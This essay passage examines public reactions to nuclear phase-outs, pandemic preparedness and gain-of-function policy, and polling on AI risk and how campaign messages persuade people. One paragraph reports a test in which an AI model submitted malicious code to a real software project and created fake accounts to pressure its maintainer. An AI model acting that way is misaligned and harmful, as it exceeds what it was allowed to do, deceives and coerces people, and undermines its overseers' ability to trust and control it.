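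### What replaced the reactors

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates the effects of the German closures using a machine learning model trained on hourly data from German power stations. The model predicts how much each station produces at different levels of demand, fuel prices and renewable output. The paper uses it to predict production in 2011–2017 with and without the closures.

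With the closures, nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year lower (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours of the difference, imports 10 and gas 8, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. Carbon dioxide emissions from power stations were 13% higher. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and the total cost was $12.2 billion a year.

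The final version of the paper, which Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022, puts the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The working paper's estimate was already quite uncertain. A second method, based on readings from pollution monitors, put the cost of deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. That is about 540 deaths a year at the $7.9 million that the researchers assign to each life. They call the two results remarkably consistent, although the second is only about half the first. The second method counts only people within 20 kilometers of a power station, so it probably misses some deaths.

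Estimates by other researchers vary even more:

| Estimate | Deaths | Period | Assumed or estimated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues, emissions method | 1,100 a year | 2011–2017 | About half hard coal; the rest mainly imports, gas and lignite |
| Jarvis and colleagues, monitor method | About 540 a year | 2011–2017 | The same |
| *Atomausstieg* preprint | 5,800 in total | Since 2011 | Partly coal |
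| WePlanet | 24,000 in total | To March 2026 | 98% coal, 2% gas |

*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2026) is a preprint by WePlanet, an environmental group that campaigns for nuclear power. It assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all of the lost nuclear electricity. This is hard to defend, since Jarvis and colleagues found that imports made up about a fifth of the shortfall.

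Defenders of the phase-out argue that it sped up investment in wind and solar power. German coal stations produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled. Germany could therefore have avoided most of the deaths in these estimates by cutting coal sooner. Jarvis and colleagues tested the defenders' argument by assuming that the phase-out added 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by the end of the period, which lowered the estimated annual cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Part of the climate cost is also doubtful. The European Union caps emissions from power stations, so extra carbon dioxide in Germany may have meant less elsewhere, although deaths from local pollution do not cancel out in the same way.

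### The accident that did not happen

The main benefit of closing reactors is a lower chance of an accident, which nobody can observe. Jarvis and colleagues instead asked how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to break even. They multiplied their $12 billion a year by the 21 years from 2011 to 2032, and divided the total by a high estimate of what Fukushima cost:

$250 billion ÷ $750 billion ≈ 0.33

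The closures would be worth their cost only if Germany would otherwise have had at least a one in three chance of an accident like Fukushima. With the lower costs in the final version, the required chance is roughly 10% to 25%.

The real chance was probably far smaller. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of another accident on that scale within 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors. If they were as dangerous as the average reactor, the chance over 21 years would be at most about

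21 × 0.04 × (ln 2 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.01

or 1%. At those odds an accident would have to cost 10 to 25 times as much as Fukushima to justify the closures. Germany is densely populated, and at Fukushima the wind carried most of the radiation out to sea, so a German accident could well have been worse. Being that much worse is harder to believe. A very cautious government might still pay extra to avoid a disaster, but it would then have to explain why it accepted the more certain deaths from coal.

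Deschenes (2022, *Out of phase*) reports that 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey, and suggests that they did so because the harm from nuclear accidents is more visible than the harm from coal. Anyone can trace an accident to a reactor, but no doctor can link a particular death to a particular coal station. German support for the phase-out fits, on a national scale, the pattern that Slovic found.

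### Cold homes in Japan

Japan closed its reactors faster than Germany. The authorities did not let reactors restart after routine inspections, and by May 2012 none was running. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell and colleagues compared regions and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate that higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of Japan's population.

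From this they infer that ending nuclear production probably killed more people than the accident. The claim depends on a further step. Their own figures for the accident add up to about 1,360 deaths, slightly more than they found in the cities. The closures come out worse if higher prices also caused more than about 80 deaths among the other 72% of the population. If people there died at the same rate as in the cities, the national total would be far higher:

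1,280 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 4,600

That total is uncertain, because winters, housing and price rises vary widely across Japan. But higher prices affected people outside the cities too, so they probably caused at least 80 more deaths there. Campaigns to save electricity after the earthquake may also have led people to heat their homes less, regardless of price. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution.

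Over 90% of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to the accident came from the evacuation. Some evacuation was necessary, but moving frail patients out of hospitals and nursing homes was dangerous. Fear of radiation may therefore have increased deaths from both the accident and the closures.

### Support returns

American support for nuclear power fell to 44% in 2016, the lowest in Gallup's polling, five years after Fukushima and at a time of cheap energy. In 2019, 49% supported it and 49% opposed it, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?* By 2025 support had risen to 61%. Energy prices and worries about supply fit both the fall and the recovery better than accidents or discoveries about safety do.

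Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had a similar effect in Europe and Asia. Deschenes notes that South Korea paused its phase-out that year over energy security. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Even in Germany, 59% of respondents to an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD thought it was wrong to close the last reactors, while 34% thought it was right.

A country's ability to act on such a change of mind depends on what it did with its reactors. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when it closed 15 years before its license expired. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons for such closures in the United States. In 2024 the plant's owner announced that it would reopen the reactor to sell electricity to Microsoft. In Germany, by contrast, demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen,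 once one of the country's largest nuclear power stations, in October 2025.

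## Pandemic preparedness and laboratory research after COVID-19

Germany closed its reactors after an accident in Japan whose radiation killed few people. COVID-19 killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's (WHO) estimate, and disrupted life almost everywhere. Yet Congress turned down most of the money the White House requested to prepare for another pandemic, and the international agreement governments negotiated in response is still not in force.

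The fifteen million people who died in the COVID-19 pandemic were about 0.2% of humanity, so the pandemic was far smaller than a global catastrophe. A deadlier virus that spread as easily could cause one, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. The public learned that pandemics are dangerous without a campaign, so the years since 2020 are a good test of the later steps in the causal chain.

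### How long the worry lasted

In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem. By late 2022, hardly anyone did. The Pew Research Center found that the share who saw the virus as a major threat to the population's health fell from 67% in July 2020 to 21% in a report from February 2025. Much of this decline was reasonable, because vaccines and past infections had made the virus less dangerous.

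Another Pew question is a better guide to worry about future outbreaks. The share of Americans who wanted reducing the spread of infectious diseases to be a top foreign policy priority fell from 71% in 2021 to 52% in 2024. Worry about COVID-19 also differed by party from early on. In July 2020, 85% of Democrats but only 46% of Republicans called the virus a major threat to public health.

Public suspicion of laboratories grew as fear of the disease faded. In early 2020, about three in ten Americans told Pew that the virus came from a laboratory. In a 2023 YouGov poll for The Economist, about two-thirds said it definitely or probably did, including 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. The questions differed, but not enough to explain such a large change. Many virologists think the evidence favors an animal source, while some intelligence agencies lean, without much confidence, towards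 a laboratory accident.

### Money for the next pandemic

In March 2021 Congress passed a $1.9 trillion COVID-19 relief law that sent $1,400 checks to most Americans. That month President Joe Biden proposed $30 billion to prepare for future pandemics, about 1.6% as much. By July the money was in danger of being dropped from a large spending bill, according to Bankman-Fried and Winter's *Voters Support Investing in Pandemic Preparedness*. A few weeks later, their *Support For Investing in Pandemic Preparedness is Resilient to Partisan Arguments* reported that likely voters still supported the $30 billion after hearing arguments for and against it. Gabriel Bankman-Fried ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group lobbying for the money, so these polls are not neutral evidence, though the result is believable. Despite this support among voters, Congress left the money out of the bill.

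The campaign also tried to influence elections. Gabriel's brother Sam, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was the main donor to a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. In 2022 it spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who was running for Congress in Oregon on a promise to prevent pandemics. Flynn lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin, partly because the outside money became an issue. One race is weak evidence, but this one showed no sign of an issue public for pandemic prevention. Sam Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, and the wider campaign lost its funding.

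| Date | Proposal or decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Biden proposes $30 billion over four years | Congress does not fund it |
| September 2021 | The White House publishes a plan costing $65 billion over up to ten years | Congress does not fund it |
| March 2022 | Biden requests $88 billion over five years | Congress does not approve it |
| December 2022 | Congress creates a White House office for pandemic policy | The office is nearly empty by mid-2025 |
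| April 2023 | The Biden administration moves $5 billion of unspent COVID money to better vaccines and treatments | The Trump administration cancels part of the program |
| March 2025 | The Trump administration cancels about $11 billion in grants, mostly to state and local health departments | Courts block the cuts in states that sue |
| August 2025 | The Trump administration cancels 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million | A few late-stage contracts continue |

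The $11 billion was left over from the COVID-19 response and would have run out eventually. But health departments were also using it to track other diseases, so the cuts affected preparedness too.

By September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was urging President Trump to restore the White House's biodefense capacity, and his administration had begun to revive some of the work it had cut. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* attributes the revival to fear that AI could enable biological attacks. If so, officials were responding more to a new danger than to voters' memories of COVID-19.

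### An agreement that nobody can sign yet

In March 2021, more than 20 national leaders called for a pandemic treaty. According to WHO, its member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. They had not settled its most contentious part, an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Poorer countries want a firm guarantee of their share, because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they finish the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

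Negotiators missed their May 2026 target for finishing the annex. In September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover and what countries must do when they detect one (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). That month one of the agreement's architects warned that delay could endanger the whole process (Health Policy Watch 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). In November a French diplomat, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The new target is May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

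The United States has left the talks. All 49 Republican senators opposed the draft agreement in May 2024, and Trump ordered withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office. Elsewhere, public concern seems to have had little to do with starting or delaying the talks. Governments began them on their own initiative, and they disagree over who gets the vaccines.

### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a general cycle in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades. At first, experts know about a danger but the public does not. A dramatic event then alarms people and makes them confident that society can fix the problem. They gradually learn how much money or convenience they would have to give up to fix it, and many lose interest. In the final stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and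 programs created during the period of alarm may survive.

Attention to ozone followed this path after the aerosol ban, until the Antarctic hole revived it. COVID-19 fits the cycle less well. Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority of people at any one time, but the pandemic affected everyone. One answer is that preparedness concerns the next pandemic, which hasn't hurt anyone yet. People were also put off by the burden of controlling COVID-19, including closed schools and businesses, rather than by the cost of preparedness, which was small. Many Republicans came to distrust public health agencies as a result. The White House pandemic office barely outlasted a change of president, whereas Downs expected such institutions to last.

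The cycle is more useful as a description than as an explanation, because almost any loss of interest fits it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a bad experience will keep people committed to prevention. Even people who live in places prone to fires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to pay for preparedness.

### Votes for relief, but not for preparedness

Politicians may also neglect preparedness because it wins no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data on storms, floods and other natural disasters in American counties. They combined federal spending records, estimates of damage and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county and election they estimated

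V = C + Y + aD + bR + cP + dL

V is the share of the vote for the president's party. C accounts for lasting differences between counties, and Y for national conditions in that election year. D, R and P measure damage, relief spending and preparedness spending per person over the previous three years, on a logarithmic scale. L is the party's vote share in the last election. The method tests whether a county votes more for the president's party than usual when it has received more spending than usual.

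For relief the answer was yes, with b at about 0.45. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about three-quarters of a percentage point:

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77

Relief spending worked out at about $27,000 per extra vote. For preparedness, c was −0.14, with a statistical range of roughly −0.34 to 0.07. Voters might have rewarded preparedness slightly, but far less than they rewarded relief.

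They also estimated what preparedness is worth. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms was followed by 0.105% less damage in the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, and preparedness spending over two terms averaged $670 million, so each dollar saved about $7 within a single term:

(0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

Counting later terms brings the total to about $15, assuming a 4% interest rate and 6% annual wear on the investment. This is an average, and Healy and Malhotra note that the next project may be worth less. The figure comes from projects such as flood defenses, so it does not measure what a dollar spent on disease surveillance would save.

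Research on disaster relief found that voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. Pandemic preparedness consists almost entirely of shared goods, such as laboratories, stockpiles and trained staff. This suggests that politicians would win votes by sending out $1,400 checks but not by improving laboratories.

Voters may never have noticed preparedness spending, which came to only about $1 per person in the three years before each election. Healy and Malhotra found no voter response to the largest projects, but the government has rarely spent enough to test fairly whether voters would respond to larger sums.

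Newer research finds that voters do want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) reports majority support that persists despite counterarguments, higher taxes and cuts to other programs. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that the researchers also examined referendums and concluded that people vote for prevention too. In a 2023 survey that Georgia Tech cites, the typical respondent gave 48% of a disaster budget to preparedness, compared with about 6% in federal spending between 1985 and 2004.

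The two sets of results are compatible. Voters decide on one subject in a referendum but judge everything at once in a presidential election, so they can be concerned about prevention and support it without it being salient enough to affect their choice of president. Legislators may also misread voters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* says legislators typically assume that the public cares more about help after a disaster.

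Party loyalty also complicates this. In a study of the 2020 election, Alexander, Kriner and Reeves (2025) argue that federal aid can offset the political damage from a disaster, but only among some groups of voters.

### A city council and a new science

Governments can also try to prevent a pandemic by restricting research that might start one. Early debates over such restrictions concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by combining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause in some of this work, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines.

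That summer Harvard University planned a laboratory for the work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own scientists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, sided with them. After crowded public hearings, the city council imposed a temporary moratorium on the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents, most of them not scientists, to study the question. The board heard evidence for months and recommended allowing the research with safeguards beyond the federal ones. The council enacted these recommendations in February 1977.

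Public concern clearly influenced this decision, because elected councillors stopped work that the federal government allowed. But dissenting scientists had warned of the risks, and residents who studied the evidence chose regulation over a ban. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology, so the rules did not drive research away. There is also little evidence that they prevented a disaster, since early fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated. The federal guidelines far outlasted the dispute. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy covering all biological hazards.

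### From a pause to a ban

The modern argument is about "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or infecting new hosts. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes how researchers then voluntarily halted such work for about a year.

In 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. That July a group of scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens, and a rival group defended the research. In October the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. The accidents and the scientists' campaign explain the pause much better than public concern does, since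 voters had shown little interest in the subject and most public fear of disease that fall was about Ebola.

The pause lasted three years. The Obama administration published guidance for a replacement in January 2017, and that December the Trump administration put into effect a system in which the health department reviewed risky proposals one at a time. Experts had designed the system over several years, and a change of party in the White House did not stop it, so voters and party politics seem to have had little influence on it.

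COVID-19 made research on risky pathogens a political issue. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced stricter rules for this research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded research in Wuhan. The rules were narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists had opposed. Public suspicion may have helped to put the rules on the agenda, but scientists had a large say in what the rules covered.

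Those rules never took effect. On May 5, 2025, the day before they were due to start, Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and write a new policy. By September the administration had missed deadlines in the order, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine. The administration released the policy in July 2026.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent board must review proposals that might fall under the ban. Researchers who fail to recognize and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy gives agencies 180 days to issue detailed guidance in one passage (until January 2027) but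 120 days in another (until November 2026). The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review board are in place.

Party politics explains this last change better than public opinion does. Most Americans already suspected a laboratory leak when Biden chose closer review over a ban. A month before issuing his order, Trump replaced the government's main COVID-19 website with a page arguing that the virus came from a laboratory leak. If he had lost the 2024 election, the Biden rules would probably have taken effect in May 2025, but few voters are likely to have chosen him for his views on pathogen research.

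### Do the limits reduce the risk?

Supporters of limits argue that even a small chance of a pathogen escaping from a laboratory is too high if it could cause a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of research on a highly transmissible, deadly flu virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led some of the bird flu research, replied with an estimate of less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than a million times lower than even the low end of the first estimate. No plausible number of accident-free years could show whether that low end or Fouchier's figure is closer to the truth, and estimates of the risk of nuclear war have the same problem.

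Opponents of the new policy on gain-of-function research argue that the research helps scientists recognize dangerous strains and develop vaccines. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

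The reactions of two experts suggest that the problem with the 2026 policy is poor drafting as well as strictness. Lipsitch has long wanted tighter controls, while Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has warned against impeding useful research. Both largely welcomed the 2024 rules, which Lipsitch gave an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), but neither was happy with the 2026 policy. In Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", and Gronvall thinks it is meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally.

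The suspensions so far support the complaint that the limits are too broad. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden global catastrophe.

The policy is also too narrow in some respects. It does not ban privately funded research, which would require further legislation, or most work done purely on computers. It cuts off US money for research in countries such as China but cannot stop research those countries fund themselves. An American funding ban would have prevented COVID-19 only if the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory rather than an animal, and the work responsible depended on American money.

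The policy does address one danger that could plausibly kill a large share of humanity, though only in a footnote. It bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life, which immune systems might be unable to fight. A group of scientists publicized that danger in December 2024, when hardly any voters had heard of it.

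## How worried people are about AI and what changes their minds

Nearly all voters have heard of AI, whereas hardly any have heard of mirror organisms. In June 2025, 47% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2025) that they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. Another 48% had heard a little. Most Americans also say AI worries them. It is harder to tell how many fear a catastrophe, because the answer depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

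Campaigners disagree about how to use this worry. Some warn people that AI could kill everyone. Others talk about jobs and children, and hope that the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risk.

### Three polls in three weeks

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This is a low bar, since a person could reasonably be concerned whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or thought it more likely than not.

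When people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, harming humanity on their own. Less than two weeks earlier, CBS News had reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, since someone can worry about both threats and still worry more about human misuse.

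Support for rules was even higher than concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

Majorities like these can shrink once opponents make their case. The question about safety standards mentions slower development, but not the possibility that China would pull ahead. Support for the nuclear freeze fell by more than half when pollsters added that it would favor the Soviet Union. The argument about helping a rival may be weaker for AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, which Fortune reported in October 2026, slightly under half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to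 promote competition with China on AI.

In that poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One interviewee, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks but also brought up the film *The Terminator*. Either fear could lead someone to answer "too fast", so the 64% is a poor measure of how many people had catastrophic risk in mind.

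### Warnings from AI companies and a president who disagreed

These polls followed a summer of alarming news about AI agents. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published an investigation in October and says that no harm resulted. Leaders of the companies that train the most capable AI models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that rival companies could hold safety talks, according to the Associated Press. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage.

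The warnings and Trump's answer were opposing elite cues. If Republicans followed Trump, they should have been less worried than Democrats. In AP-NORC's polling they were, with about half saying AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in the United States, China and five other countries in December 2025, and found that left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulating AI. This fits the idea that party politics arrived later. But the result averages seven countries and the question was different, so it is a weak baseline, and the partisan gap may be older than Trump's statement. Trump's influence also had limits. Half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast, and 67% of all adults disapproved of how he was handling it.

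The effect of the company leaders is harder to see. Most Americans distrust them. In a Quinnipiac poll, 45% said they had no trust in them at all, and another 29% had not much. People may still believe a warning that goes against the speaker's commercial interest. But 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March 2026, before the summer's news. In March, 80% were already very or somewhat concerned about AI in general (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

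Americans also wanted safety rules before the warnings, although the summer of 2026 may have made people pay more attention. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Lundgren and Tallberg got a similar result by asking people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which makes it harder to agree with everything. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.

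### Did concern fall from 67% to 36%?

By contrast, some campaigners say the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that raises awareness of AI, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If that were true, the warnings about AI in those years would have failed badly.

The original survey does not support the claim. Seismic questioned about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. One round of interviews cannot measure a change over two years, and the foundation's announcement of the results, *On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025), does not mention a fall. Four months later, two Seismic staff and two co-authors wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%, citing both the Seismic survey and a 2023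 British government survey. The 67% and the 36% therefore probably come from different questions.

Different questions can easily produce a gap that large. The table combines the Quinnipiac result with figures from a YouGov poll reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* and *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (both 2025), and a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Futurism. All the polls surveyed Americans.

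| Date | What people might worry about | Answers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 | AI causing the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | AI dominating humans | Extremely, very or somewhat concerned | 69% | Verasight |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | AI dominating humans | Extremely or very concerned | 41% | Verasight |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | Loss of human oversight | Extremely, very or somewhat concerned | 85% | Verasight |
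| Jul–Aug 2025 | Loss of human oversight | Extremely or very concerned | 58% | Verasight |
| Aug 2025 | AI having consequences beyond human control | Expect this | 67% | Futurism |
| Sep 2026 | AI potentially threatening human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Sep 2026 | AI potentially threatening human survival | Very concerned | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

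Both disputed numbers appear here, in the opposite order. Someone who compared the first row with the Reuters/Ipsos result could conclude that concern had risen from 36% to 67% in nine months, but that would be just as wrong.

The answer options matter as much as the wording. Verasight offered three degrees of concern but only one alternative, "not at all concerned", so people with a mild worry had to choose "somewhat". Quinnipiac offered two answers for concern and two for lack of concern. Leaving out "somewhat" lowers Verasight's figure from 69% to 41%. The wording has a similar effect. More people will admit to worrying about losing oversight of a machine than about human extinction, because losing oversight is a much milder event.

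Opinion could also seem to change between a survey of one country and a later average of five, because attitudes toward AI differ by country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more skeptical. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the research, also finds people in China and India more positive than those in Britain and the United States. News at the time of a poll can also affect its results. *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reported that 61% of Americans held this view in May 2023, soon after well-known researchers had called for a pause in AI development.

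### What repeated questions show

Polls that repeat the same wording are a better guide to change. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023, then stayed within two points of that, and was 52% again in 2026 (Knight 2026, *Pew survey*). YouGov asks people to pick words that describe how they feel about advances in AI. In both March 2025 and spring 2026, 47% chose "concerned" and 54% chose "cautious" (YouGov 2025; YouGov 2026).

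Americans seem to think that AI will take other people's jobs rather than their own. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot. But the share of American workers worried about their own jobs or hours stayed at 34% or 35% in four YouGov polls from July 2023 to 2025.

The idea that AI could cause human extinction has spread, though from a low level. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey in which people list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The question does not mention AI, so anyone who names it does so unprompted.

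| Survey | Share naming AI, robots or computers |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory campaigns on this subject, but it acknowledges the weaknesses of its surveys. It recruits about 300 people at a time from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and some of them answer carelessly. They may also follow AI more closely than other people do. Even so, a rise from 24% to 34% is unlikely to be chance with samples of this size, and earlier samples of the same kind gave much lower figures. The Observatory thinks that faster progress in AI and what it calls "the rogue AI summer" caused the latest rise. That is plausible, but it means that events may have contributed more to it than any campaign.

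These results also suggest that the jump in general concern in 2023 had little to do with fear of extinction. Pew's figure rose by 14 points in eight months, when only about one person in eight named AI as a cause of extinction. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT had just given millions of people their first direct experience of the technology.

Seismic found in 2025 that AI mattered less to people than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, a poll in more than a dozen countries put it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). Extinction from AI is still a minority worry. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that misinformation, job losses and privacy are the most common concerns about AI, while fewer people are concerned about threats to human civilization. When YouGov gave people a list of possible catastrophes,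 16% chose robots or AI, fewer than chose an asteroid.

### Testing messages against each other

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which message would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

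Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did poorly, though mental health scored low mostly because of one unpopular message. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because a ranking must put something last even if every message works. The test also had no control group, and it compared opinions about the messages without measuring whether anyone acted on them. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because many thought retraining was their own responsibility. The most compelling theme may therefore not produce the most political action.

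Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages with three ideas from psychology. People defend themselves against reminders of death by avoiding or dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so they find fast progress in AI unrealistic. They also pay more attention to information they can relate to their own lives, and an event that has never happened is hard to relate to. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

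Past campaigns fit the third idea better than the first. Fallout in children's milk made a distant danger personal. But reminders of death did not keep millions of Americans from voting for the nuclear freeze. The paper's explanation is that many people then personally remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but a theory that can explain both success and failure this way is hard to test.

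The researchers also had a stake in the result. Two of them worked for Seismic, which campaigns to make people care about AI, one for the agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank whose page on the paper, *From catastrophic to concrete*, promotes the same conclusion. In July 2025, three months before the test, Seismic had announced that people care about AI because of their families, relationships and jobs, and the paper recommends campaigns on those subjects. However, the researchers think the extinction risk is real and want governments to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to make the extinction message look weak.

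Better evidence comes from a randomized trial in Britain by Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements. Its funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed experiments in Britain and the United States, each with eight versions. The trial it published in March 2026 covered 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index that ran up to 100, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

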